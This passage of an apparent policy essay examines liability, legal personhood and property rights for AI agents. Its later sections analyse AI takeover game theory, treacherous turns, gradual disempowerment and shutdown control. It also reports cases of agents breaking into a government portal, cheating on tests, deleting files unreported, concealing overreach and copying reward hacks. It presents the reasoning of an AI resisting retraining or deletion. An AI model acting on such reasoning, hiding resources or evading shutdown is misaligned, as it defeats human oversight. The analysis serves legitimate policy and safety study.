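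Deborah Johnson replied in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap opens depends more on human choices than on the complexity of the technology. Engineers, companies and regulators can settle in advance who must test a machine, who must watch it and who must answer if it does harm. Even when no one can predict what a machine will do, the person who releases it can know that it is unpredictable. On this view, most responsibility gaps arise because people fail to assign these duties.

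The Medicare case fits Johnson's account well. OpenAI could have foreseen that a capable agent without its usual safeguards might break into something, even if it could hardly have foreseen that a question about medical spending would end in a break-in at that portal. If the law had already required companies to contain such agents and report incidents within days, Australian officials would have had a clear breach to pursue. The recommendations are meant to create those duties after the event.

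Her reply is more convincing about liability than about guilt. A legislature can require a company to pay for harm that nobody intended, but it can't make an employee who knew nothing about a break-in deserve punishment for hacking. People who want to see a culprit condemned may still be dissatisfied. Charging the agent would satisfy them only if an agent can deserve punishment. Assigning duties also does little good when nobody can find the person who holds them, as Shambaugh discovered.

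### What personality for the software would have added

Samuels would probably have been worse off if Lido's software had been a legal person. His best hope of being paid is that three wealthy investment firms are partners in Lido. If Lido had been a separate legal person whose backers had limited liability, he could have claimed only against its treasury.

By treating the token holders as an association, the CFTC could sue one defendant, with one treasury, without identifying every member. This gave it most of what legal personality offers. The legal status belonged to the group of people, and giving the trading software its own status would have added nothing that the judgment lacked.

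If the agent in the Medicare case had counted as a responsible party, prosecutors would have had someone to charge. But the agent had no money to pay a fine, and a conviction might have drawn attention away from OpenAI, which had released it. OpenAI can pay a fine, and only OpenAI could change how it tested its agents.

The case of Tornado Cash is less clear. If its software had been a legal person, the Treasury might have imposed sanctions on it and avoided the argument about whether code is property. Americans could then have been punished for dealing with it. But the code would have kept running, and people whose stolen coins had passed through it would have been no closer to getting them back.

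Shambaugh could have sued MJ Rathbun by name. A judgment that the post was defamatory might have helped him persuade websites to remove it. But the agent had no known assets, so Shambaugh could not have expected damages. He could also have asked the websites to remove the post without suing anyone.

Legal personality might therefore have given the authorities or the victim a small advantage in two or three of these five cases, but no victim would have recovered more money. It would help victims most when an agent had its own money and an untraceable operator. Ooki was the closest case, since it had a treasury and anonymous token holders, but the court was able to enter a judgment using an old category of association law. That category would not fit the storage agent if it had no people behind it, and its customers would have to ask a court to seize the wallet as property whose owner is unknown.

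## Who pays for harm under each model

If a court seizes an agent's wallet, the agent's victims can recover only what is in it. If the wallet holds $200,000 and the storage customers have lost $1,000,000, they go without the other $800,000, regardless of who is legally responsible. The shortfall also makes accidents more likely, because a company has less reason to prevent losses larger than it can pay. The same problem weakened Milei's argument about bankruptcy.

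Economists call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed mathematically that such a party takes too little care and is too willing to do dangerous things. A party with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it can lose at most $100 million.

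### The price of a second copy

Suppose, using invented figures, that the storage agent has a 2% chance each year of destroying files worth $1,000,000. Keeping a second copy of everything out of the agent's reach costs $10,000 a year and cuts the chance to 0.5%. Suppose also that the business is under strict liability, meaning it must pay for any loss it causes, however careful it was.

An owner who would have to pay all the damages buys the second copy, because it costs $10,000 and lowers the expected damages by $15,000, from $20,000 to $5,000.

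Now suppose the business belongs to a company with $200,000, whose owner has limited liability. The second copy lowers the company's expected payment from $4,000 to $1,000. That saves $3,000, which is less than the copy's $10,000 price, so the company doesn't buy it. The company would need about $667,000 before the copy paid for itself, since 1.5% of $667,000 is $10,000.

The break-even point depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a business pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would accept the second copy as reasonable care, buying it removes the company's liability entirely, so the company saves 2% of its assets instead of 1.5%. It would then buy the copy once it had $500,000, though a company with $200,000 would skip it under either rule. Shavell shows that, in general, parties start taking proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than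 under strict liability. But under negligence, the victims of a careful business get nothing.

### Ten companies instead of one

Suppose one owner runs ten such storage businesses, each with its own agent and customers, and has $2,000,000 to put into them. If a single company holds all ten, it can pay for any one loss in full, so it has good reason to buy the second copies. If the owner instead forms ten companies with $200,000 each, none can pay for a loss in full, and none buys a second copy. The table gives approximate yearly figures, assuming the ten risks are independent.

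| | One company with $2,000,000 | Ten companies with $200,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on second copies | $100,000 | $0 |
| Expected harm to customers | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected damages paid | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected harm left unpaid | Almost none | $160,000 |
| Owner's total expected cost | $150,000 | $40,000 |

Splitting the business saves the owner $110,000 a year and leaves customers with $160,000 of expected losses that nobody will pay for. At Delaware's proposed fee, the registration costs that Arbel and colleagues expect to discourage splitting would be only $9,000 a year for nine more companies.

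Putting the ten businesses back into one company would not always help customers. Suppose all ten agents run on the same AI model, and an update causes each of them to destroy its customers' files on the same afternoon, doing $10,000,000 of harm. The owner has $2,000,000 in total across the business, whether it is split into ten companies or held in one, so the customers recover 20 cents on the dollar.

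Claudio Zucca's 2026 paper *Personhood for AI Entities* is about this combination of splitting and shared defects. In the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when it is compatible with efficient care. Businesses and insurers usually pool the risk of accidents, so the many who have none in a given year pay for the few who do. Pooling fails when a shared model has a defect, because everyone has the accident at once. The developer's incentives then matter most, since the developer can fix the model for everybody, but under current rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause.

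Zucca compares this arrangement to a securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans it has made and sells investors the right to the repayments. Once the bank has passed on the risk, it has less reason to check that the borrowers can pay. The developer is like the bank, and the victims are like investors who bear whatever losses remain when the other money has run out, except that the victims never chose the investment and can't put a price on it.

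Securitisation rules require the seller to keep at least 5% of the risk. Zucca finds that efficient care would require an AI developer to keep nearly all of the loss that deployers can't pay. In the storage example, that loss is $8,000,000, so a 5% share would be only $400,000. If nobody outside the developer can observe its safety work, Zucca would have the developer bear the full $10,000,000 of harm from its defects.

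Capital rules can also fail to cover this risk. Insurance regulators commonly require enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of outcomes. If the faulty update had a 0.4% chance of happening in a given year, a developer could meet that requirement without holding any capital for it. Halving the chance would not lower the requirement, so the rule would not reward the developer for making the model safer.

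Zucca proposes adding together the liability of all entities under common control, so that an owner gains nothing by splitting a business. In the example, this would make the whole $2,000,000 available for a single loss. But it would do nothing if ten unrelated people owned the ten companies, and it would be hard to enforce against an owner who hid behind other people's names. Zucca would also make developers liable for harm from defects in their models and require them to hold capital to pay for it. This would bring in the developer's money when an update goes wrong, but developers who, according to *From Slaves to Synths?*, "program autonomy into systems and then disclaim control" would resist it. Finally, Zucca would have regulators judge capital rules by how careful they make people, as well as by whether they keep companies solvent.

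### Would the agent itself take care?

In an A-corp, an AI manager would decide whether to buy the second copy, instead of the owner. Arbel and colleagues expect a capable manager to take precautions, because paying damages would use up the money and computing power it needs for its goals. The AI would not have to feel fear for this to hold. They have also put a simulation online so that sceptics can change the legal payoffs and watch how language models respond.

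The argument makes several assumptions about the AI and the penalty. The AI's goals must last long enough for it to need money next month, which may not be true of an agent whose only task is to move some files this afternoon. Causing the harm can't itself be one of its goals. The agent must also know about the penalty, and the penalty must take away resources that this agent needs, not ones that only an unrelated copy uses.

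Even if all of this holds, an AI manager that cares only about its company's $200,000 will skip the second copy, just as a human owner would. It would buy the copy only if the company's future earnings raised its potential loss to about $667,000. The parties in Shavell's model already respond to incentives, so an AI manager that does the same doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem.

Experiments give a mixed picture of how AI agents react to penalties. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models in the role of purchasing assistant for an imaginary company. A state regulation required the company to use suppliers with an environmental certificate for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for an order of toner cartridges, and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

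When the instructions gave the rule as a command and did not mention a fine, ten of the twelve models always obeyed. When the experimenters added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, five models still always obeyed, but the other seven obeyed less often. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where more parents arrived late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price.

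This partly supports Arbel and colleagues. The fine was no larger than the $2,400 saved by breaking the rule, and an audit was unlikely, so the models that switched suppliers chose the option with the lower expected cost. The result also suggests that a penalty set too low can be worse than none, which is a concern if a company would bear only $200,000 of a $1,000,000 loss. But some models did not choose the cheaper option. In another version, the instructions described certification as optional but made an audit likely and set the fine at $7,200, so the certified supplier was cheaper on average. Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier only 18% of the time, though the word "optional" may have influenced it more than the fine did.

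The company would have paid the fines in these tests, so the models had nothing of their own to lose. The twelve models tested also did not include the strongest ones of late 2026.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports on sanctions against the agents themselves in a simulated society. Most of the sanctioned agents committed another crime, after a median of one hour of game time. A single agent, called Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried on. Its profile asked it to create conflict, and its reasoning treated a report against it as more conflict, not as something to avoid. Since nearly all the sanctions fell on one unusual agent, the result is weak evidence of how often deterrence fails, but it clearly shows that deterrence can depend on an agent's goals. The paper concludes that courts and regulators can still act on the organisations that run agents.

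Other simulations instruct the agent to care about money. *Law in Silico* (2025) makes maximising capital the "sole mission" of a company's AI and tells it to consider future penalties. That is a reasonable way to study how a profit-seeking company might react to a new law, but it can't show whether an agent without such instructions would care about losing money. A better test would give an agent a goal unrelated to money, run it for months on a fund that paid for its computing, and see whether it took precautions to protect the fund.

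Arbel and colleagues would keep limited liability for an A-corp's human owners, partly because they think penalising owners for harm they had no practical way to prevent deters nothing. They overlook that liability can also deter an owner from running the agent at all. Suppose no precaution is available, the chance of a $1,000,000 loss stays at 2%, and the storage business earns $12,000 a year before paying for any harm. A fully liable owner expects to pay $20,000 in damages and closes the business, which is the right decision because the business does more harm than good. An owner protected by a company with $200,000 expects the company to pay only $4,000 and keeps the business open.

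Arbel and colleagues would still let courts make owners pay an A-corp's debts ("piercing the corporate veil") if the A-corp had too little capital, if the owner mixed its money with their own, or if it was a cover for fraud. They would also consider unlimited liability if experience showed that owners should pay more.

### Minimum capital and compulsory insurance

The most direct remedy is to require the business to have more money. With $667,000 it would have reason to buy the second copy, and with $1,000,000 it could pay for a loss. The Delaware House of Representatives draft would require applicants to prove that both they and the AIC have adequate capital. But a high minimum keeps out businesses that would do more good than harm but can't raise the money. For that reason, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that the best minimum is lower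 than the full amount of harm a business could cause.

With compulsory insurance, the storage company needs only enough money for the premium, not $1,000,000. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, full cover would cost $20,000 a year without the second copy and $5,000 with it. If the insurer can check that the copy exists, it will offer the lower price, and the company will spend $10,000 on the copy to save $15,000 on the premium. If the insurer can't check, it has to charge the same either way, and the company has no reason to buy the copy because the insurer will pay for any loss. Shavell therefore prefers compulsory insurance to a capital requirement where insurers can observe how careful a business is, but finds that insurance may be worse where they can't.

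An insurer could inspect a second copy of some files fairly easily, but it would find it much harder to judge whether the next version of a model will be more reckless than the last. A shared defect would also leave the insurer with claims far above its premiums, because ten premiums of $5,000 bring in $50,000 and the faulty update would produce $10,000,000 in claims. In late 2025, AIG and two other insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies.

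The case for either requirement also depends on who is harmed. Shavell argues that both tend to be undesirable when the victims are a company's own customers, because customers who understand the risk will pay less for a dangerous service. The storage customers could ask about backups before they signed up, but people whose records sit behind a government health portal can't choose which AI agents try to break into it. Compulsory insurance is therefore easier to justify for agents that can harm strangers.

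### Making the developer pay

Strict liability for the deployer achieves little if the deployer has only $200,000. Under strict liability for the developer, the liable party usually has more money and can change the model. But the developer doesn't decide whether a storage business keeps a second copy, and a business that expected the developer to pay for everything would have even less reason to keep one. It makes more sense for each party to be liable for what it controls, and for the developer to also pay for its model's defects when the deployer can't.

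Shavell similarly concludes that vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for another's wrongs, improves safety most when the party that pays can observe how careful the other one is. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can monitor a deployer and cut it off, but one that has released its model for anyone to download usually can't do either. Fagan suggests that courts could hold a company strictly liable for an ownerless agent that descends from its software, which again works only if someone can trace the connection.

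The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive establishes a form of developer liability. It covers products that enter the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people for damage that a defect causes, even if it was not careless. The victim still has to prove the defect and that it caused the damage, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. Unless a country chooses otherwise, the manufacturer can defend itself by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. That could be a large exception for AI, because developers often don't understand why their models fail.

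Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of loss. It covers destroyed data unless the data were for professional use. A customer whose family photographs disappeared could claim the cost of restoring them, but a company that lost its accounts would have to rely on its contract or on national law. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

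A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring claims based on carelessness. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims against a careless deployer still depend largely on each country's own law.

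### The storage business under the four positions

If every power must trace back to a responsible person, the customers can claim against whoever deployed the agent. Agency law identifies who owes the money but doesn't ensure that they have it. A deployer with $2,000,000 of personal property will buy the second copy and can pay for a loss. But the responsible person may be a company with $200,000, which will not buy the copy and will pay only a fifth of the damage.

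An AI-run company with human owners also starts with $200,000. The customers might get more from the owners by piercing the corporate veil or, in Delaware, by enforcing the owner's duty to add capital, if courts read that duty literally. The main financial advantage of creating a new type of company is that a legislature can require insurance or more capital in exchange for limited liability. Without such requirements, the new type is no better for victims than an ordinary company.

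An ownerless agent also has $200,000 in its wallet, but it has no owner whom a court could order to add more. In Argentina, the promoter's liability would normally have ended by then. *Operational Agency* describes a proposal to make advanced AI a legal person that must carry insurance, with its human creators liable only for egregious conduct. A $1,000,000 policy would pay the storage customers in full, which an uninsured company could not do. But if the agent lets the policy lapse, there is no owner to penalise and the agent may have little left to take. The law could require cloud providers to check for a valid policy before selling the agent computing power, though this would work only with providers that obeyed.

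A ban on AI personhood doesn't increase the money available to compensate the customers. They can claim against the deployer, as under the first position. If nobody can find the deployer, they can share the $200,000 in the wallet, provided a court manages to seize that money.

The faulty update leaves $8,000,000 unpaid under all four positions if each business has $200,000 and no insurance. Developer liability could cover that under any of them, if the courts can reach the developer and it can afford to pay. Otherwise, the remaining option is a compensation fund. Shavell notes that New Jersey makes car insurers contribute to a fund for people injured by uninsured drivers. A similar levy on AI developers or cloud providers could pay the storage customers, even if nobody found out who had started the agent. But a flat levy would cost a careful developer as much as a careless one, so it would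 compensate victims without making the models safer.

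## Would property rights make AI agents safer or harder to control?

A compensation fund can repay lost money, but it can't help people who have lost control of the AI systems around them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that letting capable AIs own assets, make contracts and sue for damage in their own right would make this loss of control less likely, because an AI that profits from living alongside people has less reason to turn on them. The opposite view is that property rights would increase the risk by giving AIs the money they would need to turn on people successfully.

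Salib and Goldstein later helped design the A-corp, but this proposal goes further because the AI itself would own what it earned. It applies to future AIs that have goals people don't share, can plan strategically and are very roughly as capable as humans. The argument doesn't depend on whether they are conscious. Salib and Goldstein think today's models are too weak to qualify, since people can still switch them off.

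### Why both sides would attack

Suppose a far more capable successor to the storage agent does its job but also wants to find prime numbers, so it uses some of its company's computing power to search for them. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the company will want to retrain or delete it. The AI can foresee that either would end its search for primes, which gives it a reason to resist. Because the police and the government would side with the owner, the AI could end up fighting them as well as the company.

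Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and AIs each choose once whether to attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. An AI attack is anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. Each side would try to make its attack permanent, since anything less risks retaliation.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
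|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving humans alone. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The figures are illustrative, but they reflect the assumptions that a successful attacker gains a lot, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most.

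Threatening punishment doesn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Salib and Goldstein suppose that such a right raises an obedient AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and leaves humans with 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, and humans still prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack yields only 3,999 instead of 5,000, there isn't enough to give the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, so the right can't prevent a war. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that only costs them money.

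### How trade changes the game

Contracts between humans and AIs can benefit both sides. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computer time, which it could use to find prime numbers. Each side would be tempted to take what the other provided and give nothing back if no court could enforce the contract. Enforcement leads both to keep the bargain, and Salib and Goldstein assign each side a payoff of 3 for each such deal.

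An agreement between humans and an AI not to go to war would be worthless, because after a successful attack no court would remain to enforce it. Small deals are enforceable and repeatable. If each deal earns each side 3, then after 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by a surprise attack in this example. The AI needs property rights to keep its earnings. It also needs the right to sue anyone who damages it, since otherwise people could get a better price by threatening to destroy it.

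In this model, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the AI expects humans to attack, attacking first still gives it 1,000 instead of nothing. The outcome depends on how much the two sides trust each other and how much trade is worth. If a lifetime of trade is worth 5,001, an AI that sees even a 1% chance of a human attack does better by striking first. If trade is worth 10,000, it does better by trading unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above about 83%. Salib and Goldstein therefore want legislatures to grant the rights before AIs are dangerous. People could simply take everything a weak AI produced, so giving that up would be a credible sign that they meant to cooperate.

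The figure of 1,667 deals is less reassuring than it looks, because the model gives an attacker a total of 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if its earlier profits disappeared. An AI that could keep those profits would compare 5,000 only with the value of future trade. If each deal had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being the last, future trade would be worth about 3,000, and the AI would do better to attack no matter how many deals it had already made. Placing less value on later deals limits the total value of future trade, possibly to less than 5,000, whereas Salib and Goldstein say it would generally just mean that peace needed more deals.

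Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less violence between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups had historically traded. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. The evidence also may not apply to AI agents, because no human group has been able to copy itself or double its abilities in a few years.

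### Where the argument breaks down

Salib and Goldstein's bargain works only if the AI has lasting goals, which it also needs for damages to deter it. An agent without such goals gains nothing from next year's trade, but it also has little reason to start a war to protect its future, so the bargain isn't needed. The case is harder when a developer can change the AI's goals by retraining it. The AI that made the bargain may then not be the one that benefits, so it has less reason to be patient.

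An AI must also trust human courts and legislatures, although it could not vote. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies can't vote either, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless. The comparison is partly fair, but a foreign company usually has human owners and a government that can complain on its behalf. An AI with neither might reasonably expect people to confiscate its money once they had learned to do without the AI. Trade would then be worth little to it, and the original dilemma would return.

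Trade must remain worthwhile even when AIs are better than people at everything. Economists use comparative advantage to explain how it could. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour should pay an accountant $300 to prepare a tax return that the lawyer could finish in half an hour, because that half-hour is worth $500. Likewise, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, since every chip it uses to control a repair robot is one it can't use to search for primes. It could pay them in medical discoveries that it can make with few resources.

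That arrangement fails if the AI is short of something people need to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let people starve. Even without such a shortage, comparative advantage shows only that some trade can benefit both sides. People might still earn too little from it to live on.

Finally, the AI must not be able to win easily. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects to end up with 40%, so both would prefer a peace that gave them more. If the AI instead has a 95% chance of winning, it expects 76% from the war, while humans expect 4%. Peace is still possible, but the AI won't accept less than 76%. If the war destroyed only 1%, the AI would demand at least 94%. People could therefore lose control of almost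 all the world's resources without a war, even before the AI was certain to win one.

Salib and Goldstein admit that rights could make matters worse if an AI used its earnings to become unbeatable. Rights would then have delayed a war from a time when people might have won to a time when they were sure to lose. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI could not buy weapons or pay for political influence, and it could improve its own abilities only under human oversight. It might have to keep a record of how it used its computing power and give regulators a copy of its model. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped the AI towards dominance, since a violation might cause no immediate harm. AIs would also have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves.

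These duties are sensible, but regulators could enforce them only against violations they detected. An AI could set up a company to do the research, or pay someone to lobby without saying who the client was. Criminals already use middlemen for both purposes.

### Gradual disempowerment

An agent with money can rent computers, including some from a second provider to hold a copy of itself. It can also employ people, who will then have a personal interest in keeping it running. If the storage agent paid forty salaries in a small town, its staff, its landlord and probably the mayor would oppose shutting it down.

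*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) explains how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. Governments and businesses have served people partly because they needed them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. The losses reinforce each other, since whoever gains economic power can use it to influence politics and culture, and political decisions can then shift more of the economy towards AI. Each decision along the way may be reasonable, such as replacing an accountant with a cheaper AI.

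This could happen even if people owned every AI, but property rights for AIs would remove one source of human influence, the income from owning them. Suppose AIs begin with 1% of a country's wealth, and their wealth grows by 20% a year while human wealth grows by 3%. After 31 years, the AIs own more than half. They could get there without breaking any law, just by saving more of what they earn, and unlike human fortunes, theirs never have to pass to heirs at death.

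Arbel and colleagues think that without A-corps, much of the profit from automation may go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who had lost their jobs, or to everyone. Taxes might discourage work less among AIs than among people, since AIs may have no use for leisure. People would still have the vote and could keep AIs out of critical industries or limit the size of an A-corp until it had earned their trust.

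The comparison with concentrated ownership is reasonable, especially because an A-corp has human owners. But the answer assumes that voters will still be able to make governments tax and regulate AI even when those voters contribute little to the economy, which Kulveit and co-authors doubt. It is also in tension with Salib and Goldstein's theory of peace. In that theory, AIs keep trading because they trust people not to take their earnings, but the answer relies on people taking a large share of those earnings to avoid disempowerment. A moderate, predictable tax might satisfy both requirements, but one large enough to support most of the population might not.

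### Treacherous turns

An AI might also behave well while it is weak and attack once it is strong enough to win, which researchers call a treacherous turn. The concern is that A-corps would help such an AI acquire the money it needs to become that strong.

Arbel and colleagues reply that an AI that wants resources will look for them anyway. An A-corp would encourage it to do so where the authorities could see its assets, confiscate them and close the company down. It would also give the AI a lawful way to pursue its goals, which would make rebellion less attractive. If one A-corp did rebel, others that profited from the legal order would have a reason to stop it. Each A-corp would also need tools to monitor its own sub-agents, and regulators could use the same tools to monitor A-corps.

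Visible assets would help investigators after an A-corp had broken the law, but an AI planning a treacherous turn would obey the law until it no longer needed to. Until then, its accounts would look like those of any honest business. The offer of lawful profit is another form of the trade argument, which works least well on an AI that expects to win easily.

Relying on other A-corps to intervene also assumes that they would resist bad behaviour instead of joining in. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. The agents could see one another's work, and some could pass an automatic check by cheating. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating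 neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These experiments suggest that having many agents is a weak safeguard when most of them run on a few similar models and readily copy what they see. The experiments don't show that A-corps would join a rebellion, because the agents tested were teammates with nothing to lose, whereas rival A-corps could lose money if one of them rebelled.

The A-corp also offers AIs less than the original theory requires. Because its human owner could empty and close it, an AI manager would have little reason to expect decades of profitable trade. Arbel and colleagues suggest paying AI managers a salary, an idea they say Goldstein and Salib's *AI Rights for Economic Flourishing* (2025) discusses further, but this would help only while the owner kept paying it. Human ownership makes the A-corp easier to control than an AI that owns its own fund, but it weakens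 the incentive that was supposed to keep AIs peaceful.

### Do today's agents keep within limits?

An agent that ignores limits on small jobs is a poor candidate for a bank account. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests on AI models. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and it covers 20 models across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

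Faisal describes a run that resembles the storage agent's accident. An agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished the job without reporting the deletion.

The results make it hard to justify one rule for all AI agents, since the worst model cheated nearly eighty times as often as the best. Even an agent that cheated on only 0.8% of its tasks would cheat eight times a year if it did a thousand tasks, although the rate may be lower in ordinary work than in tests designed to catch cheating.

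Telling agents about penalties can make them break rules less often. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security firm Dreadnode, 22 models attempting hacking challenges cheated 33.0% of the time when given no instructions about cheating. The rate fell to 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But four models cheated more often after a warning, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test. An agent with its own money might similarly obey a law in the accounts that regulators could see and break it elsewhere.

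Agents that exceed their limits often try to hide it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue compiled for a risk report covering early 2026, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond what it was supposed to do and tried to conceal something. The catalogue includes only known incidents, so it can't show how common they are. Concealment matters here because a court can't freeze an account it doesn't know about.

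Small-scale cheating may also lead to worse behaviour. Anthropic found in August that models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously, as reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Developers have written rules against the behaviour that worries opponents of AI property. OpenAI forbade its models, in the 2025 versions of the Model Spec that sets out how they should behave, to treat self-preservation, avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power and other resources as goals in themselves. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to seek power in unauthorised ways or undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down, though it may object openly. Anthropic also wrote that giving AIs high-stakes power that nobody could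 take back calls for extreme caution, and that it wanted to avoid making such decisions for now.

These rules describe what developers aim for, and the cheating rates show that training doesn't always achieve it. The rules would also be hard to apply to an agent that owned a fund. Such an agent would have to keep earning money to pay for its computing and would have a financial reason to avoid being switched off. A developer might have to rewrite the rules before the agent could run a business for itself.

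The rules also raise a problem for Salib and Goldstein. If developers succeed in training AIs to want nothing for themselves, property gives those AIs no extra reason to behave. The bargain is useful only for AIs whose training failed in this respect, and those are the most dangerous ones to give money to.

None of these tests settles what an agent would do with its own property, because they mostly measure short, low-stakes jobs that it does for somebody else. A high cheating rate is a good reason to refuse an agent a fund, but a low rate is weaker evidence that it would give the fund back, especially because an AI planning a treacherous turn would try to pass. A more relevant test would let agents manage small funds for several months, then order them without warning to hand over the keys. Some should have an apparent chance to hide money first. Even an agent that passed every time with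 $10,000 might not give up $10 billion.

### Who could stop the agent

Suppose the storage agent has started attacking its competitors' servers. A cloud provider in another country is running a copy of it, and half of its money is abroad. The four positions differ on who would have the power to stop it.

| Position | Who can stop it | How quickly | The copy and the money abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
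| Every power traces back to a responsible person | The principal, or a court that gives the principal an order | Within minutes, if the principal is watching and has kept access | A court can punish a principal who fails to shut down the copy and return the money |
| AIs run companies that people own | The owner or a court, and also the state in Delaware's planned trial | Within minutes if the owner has a working off-switch, but perhaps months if only the AI holds the master key | A receiver can claim the company's money, but someone must still shut down the copy |
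| Agents hold assets with no owner | A court, or a company on which the agent depends | As long as it takes to find the agent's computers and funds and persuade someone to act | Foreign courts or companies must cooperate, and bitcoin may be out of reach |
| The law forbids AI personhood | The deployer if there is one, or otherwise a court or cloud provider | Within minutes with an attentive deployer, but perhaps months without one | The ban itself adds no way to reach them |

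The speeds are rough estimates, all measured from when somebody notices. OpenAI owned the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, yet it may have taken almost eight weeks to document the breach.

Copies make shutdown harder under every position. If the storage agent's copy relies on its company's credentials, cancelling them will cut it off from any provider that checks. But this won't affect a copy that has opened its own account and pays with its own money. Letting agents own property therefore weakens one of the simplest controls, which is that an agent stops when its owner stops paying.

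An identifiable person is especially useful once money has gone abroad. A Delaware judge who can't command a bank in Singapore can still jail an owner within reach who refuses to bring the money back. Arbel and colleagues hope that countries will agree to recognise one another's A-corps if they meet minimum standards, though they expect this to be slow. Such an agreement would let a Delaware A-corp do business in Singapore, but it would not stop the A-corp's computers there unless it also required Singapore to enforce Delaware's shutdown orders.

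Critics also worry that an AI with property could demand a hearing before anyone switched it off. This worry is more specific than Hoel and Aguirre's prediction that some rights for AIs will lead to others, and Salib and Goldstein's proposal gives grounds for it. Under that proposal, AIs could sue people who deliberately damaged them and would have a right to fair procedure in disputes over property and contracts, so an owner who wanted to delete an AI could face a lawsuit first.

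But a hearing can come after the government acts. In 1908 the US Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize and destroy poultry it judged rotten without first consulting the owner, who could sue afterwards if the poultry had been good. The reversible shutdown that Alexander and Simon propose could work the same way. A regulator could pause the storage agent immediately, keep a copy of its stored state and defend the decision in court within a few days, but could not permanently delete the agent until the court ruled. This would protect the agent's rights without leaving it free to attack servers during the hearing, provided the legislature wrote the power to pause it into the original grant.

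### Grants that people can take back

A right can be revocable in law but not in practice. By the time a legislature repealed the storage agent's right to own money, copies of the agent might be running in six countries, and thousands of businesses might be keeping their files with it. Revocation works only if it is technically possible and people are willing to accept the disruption.

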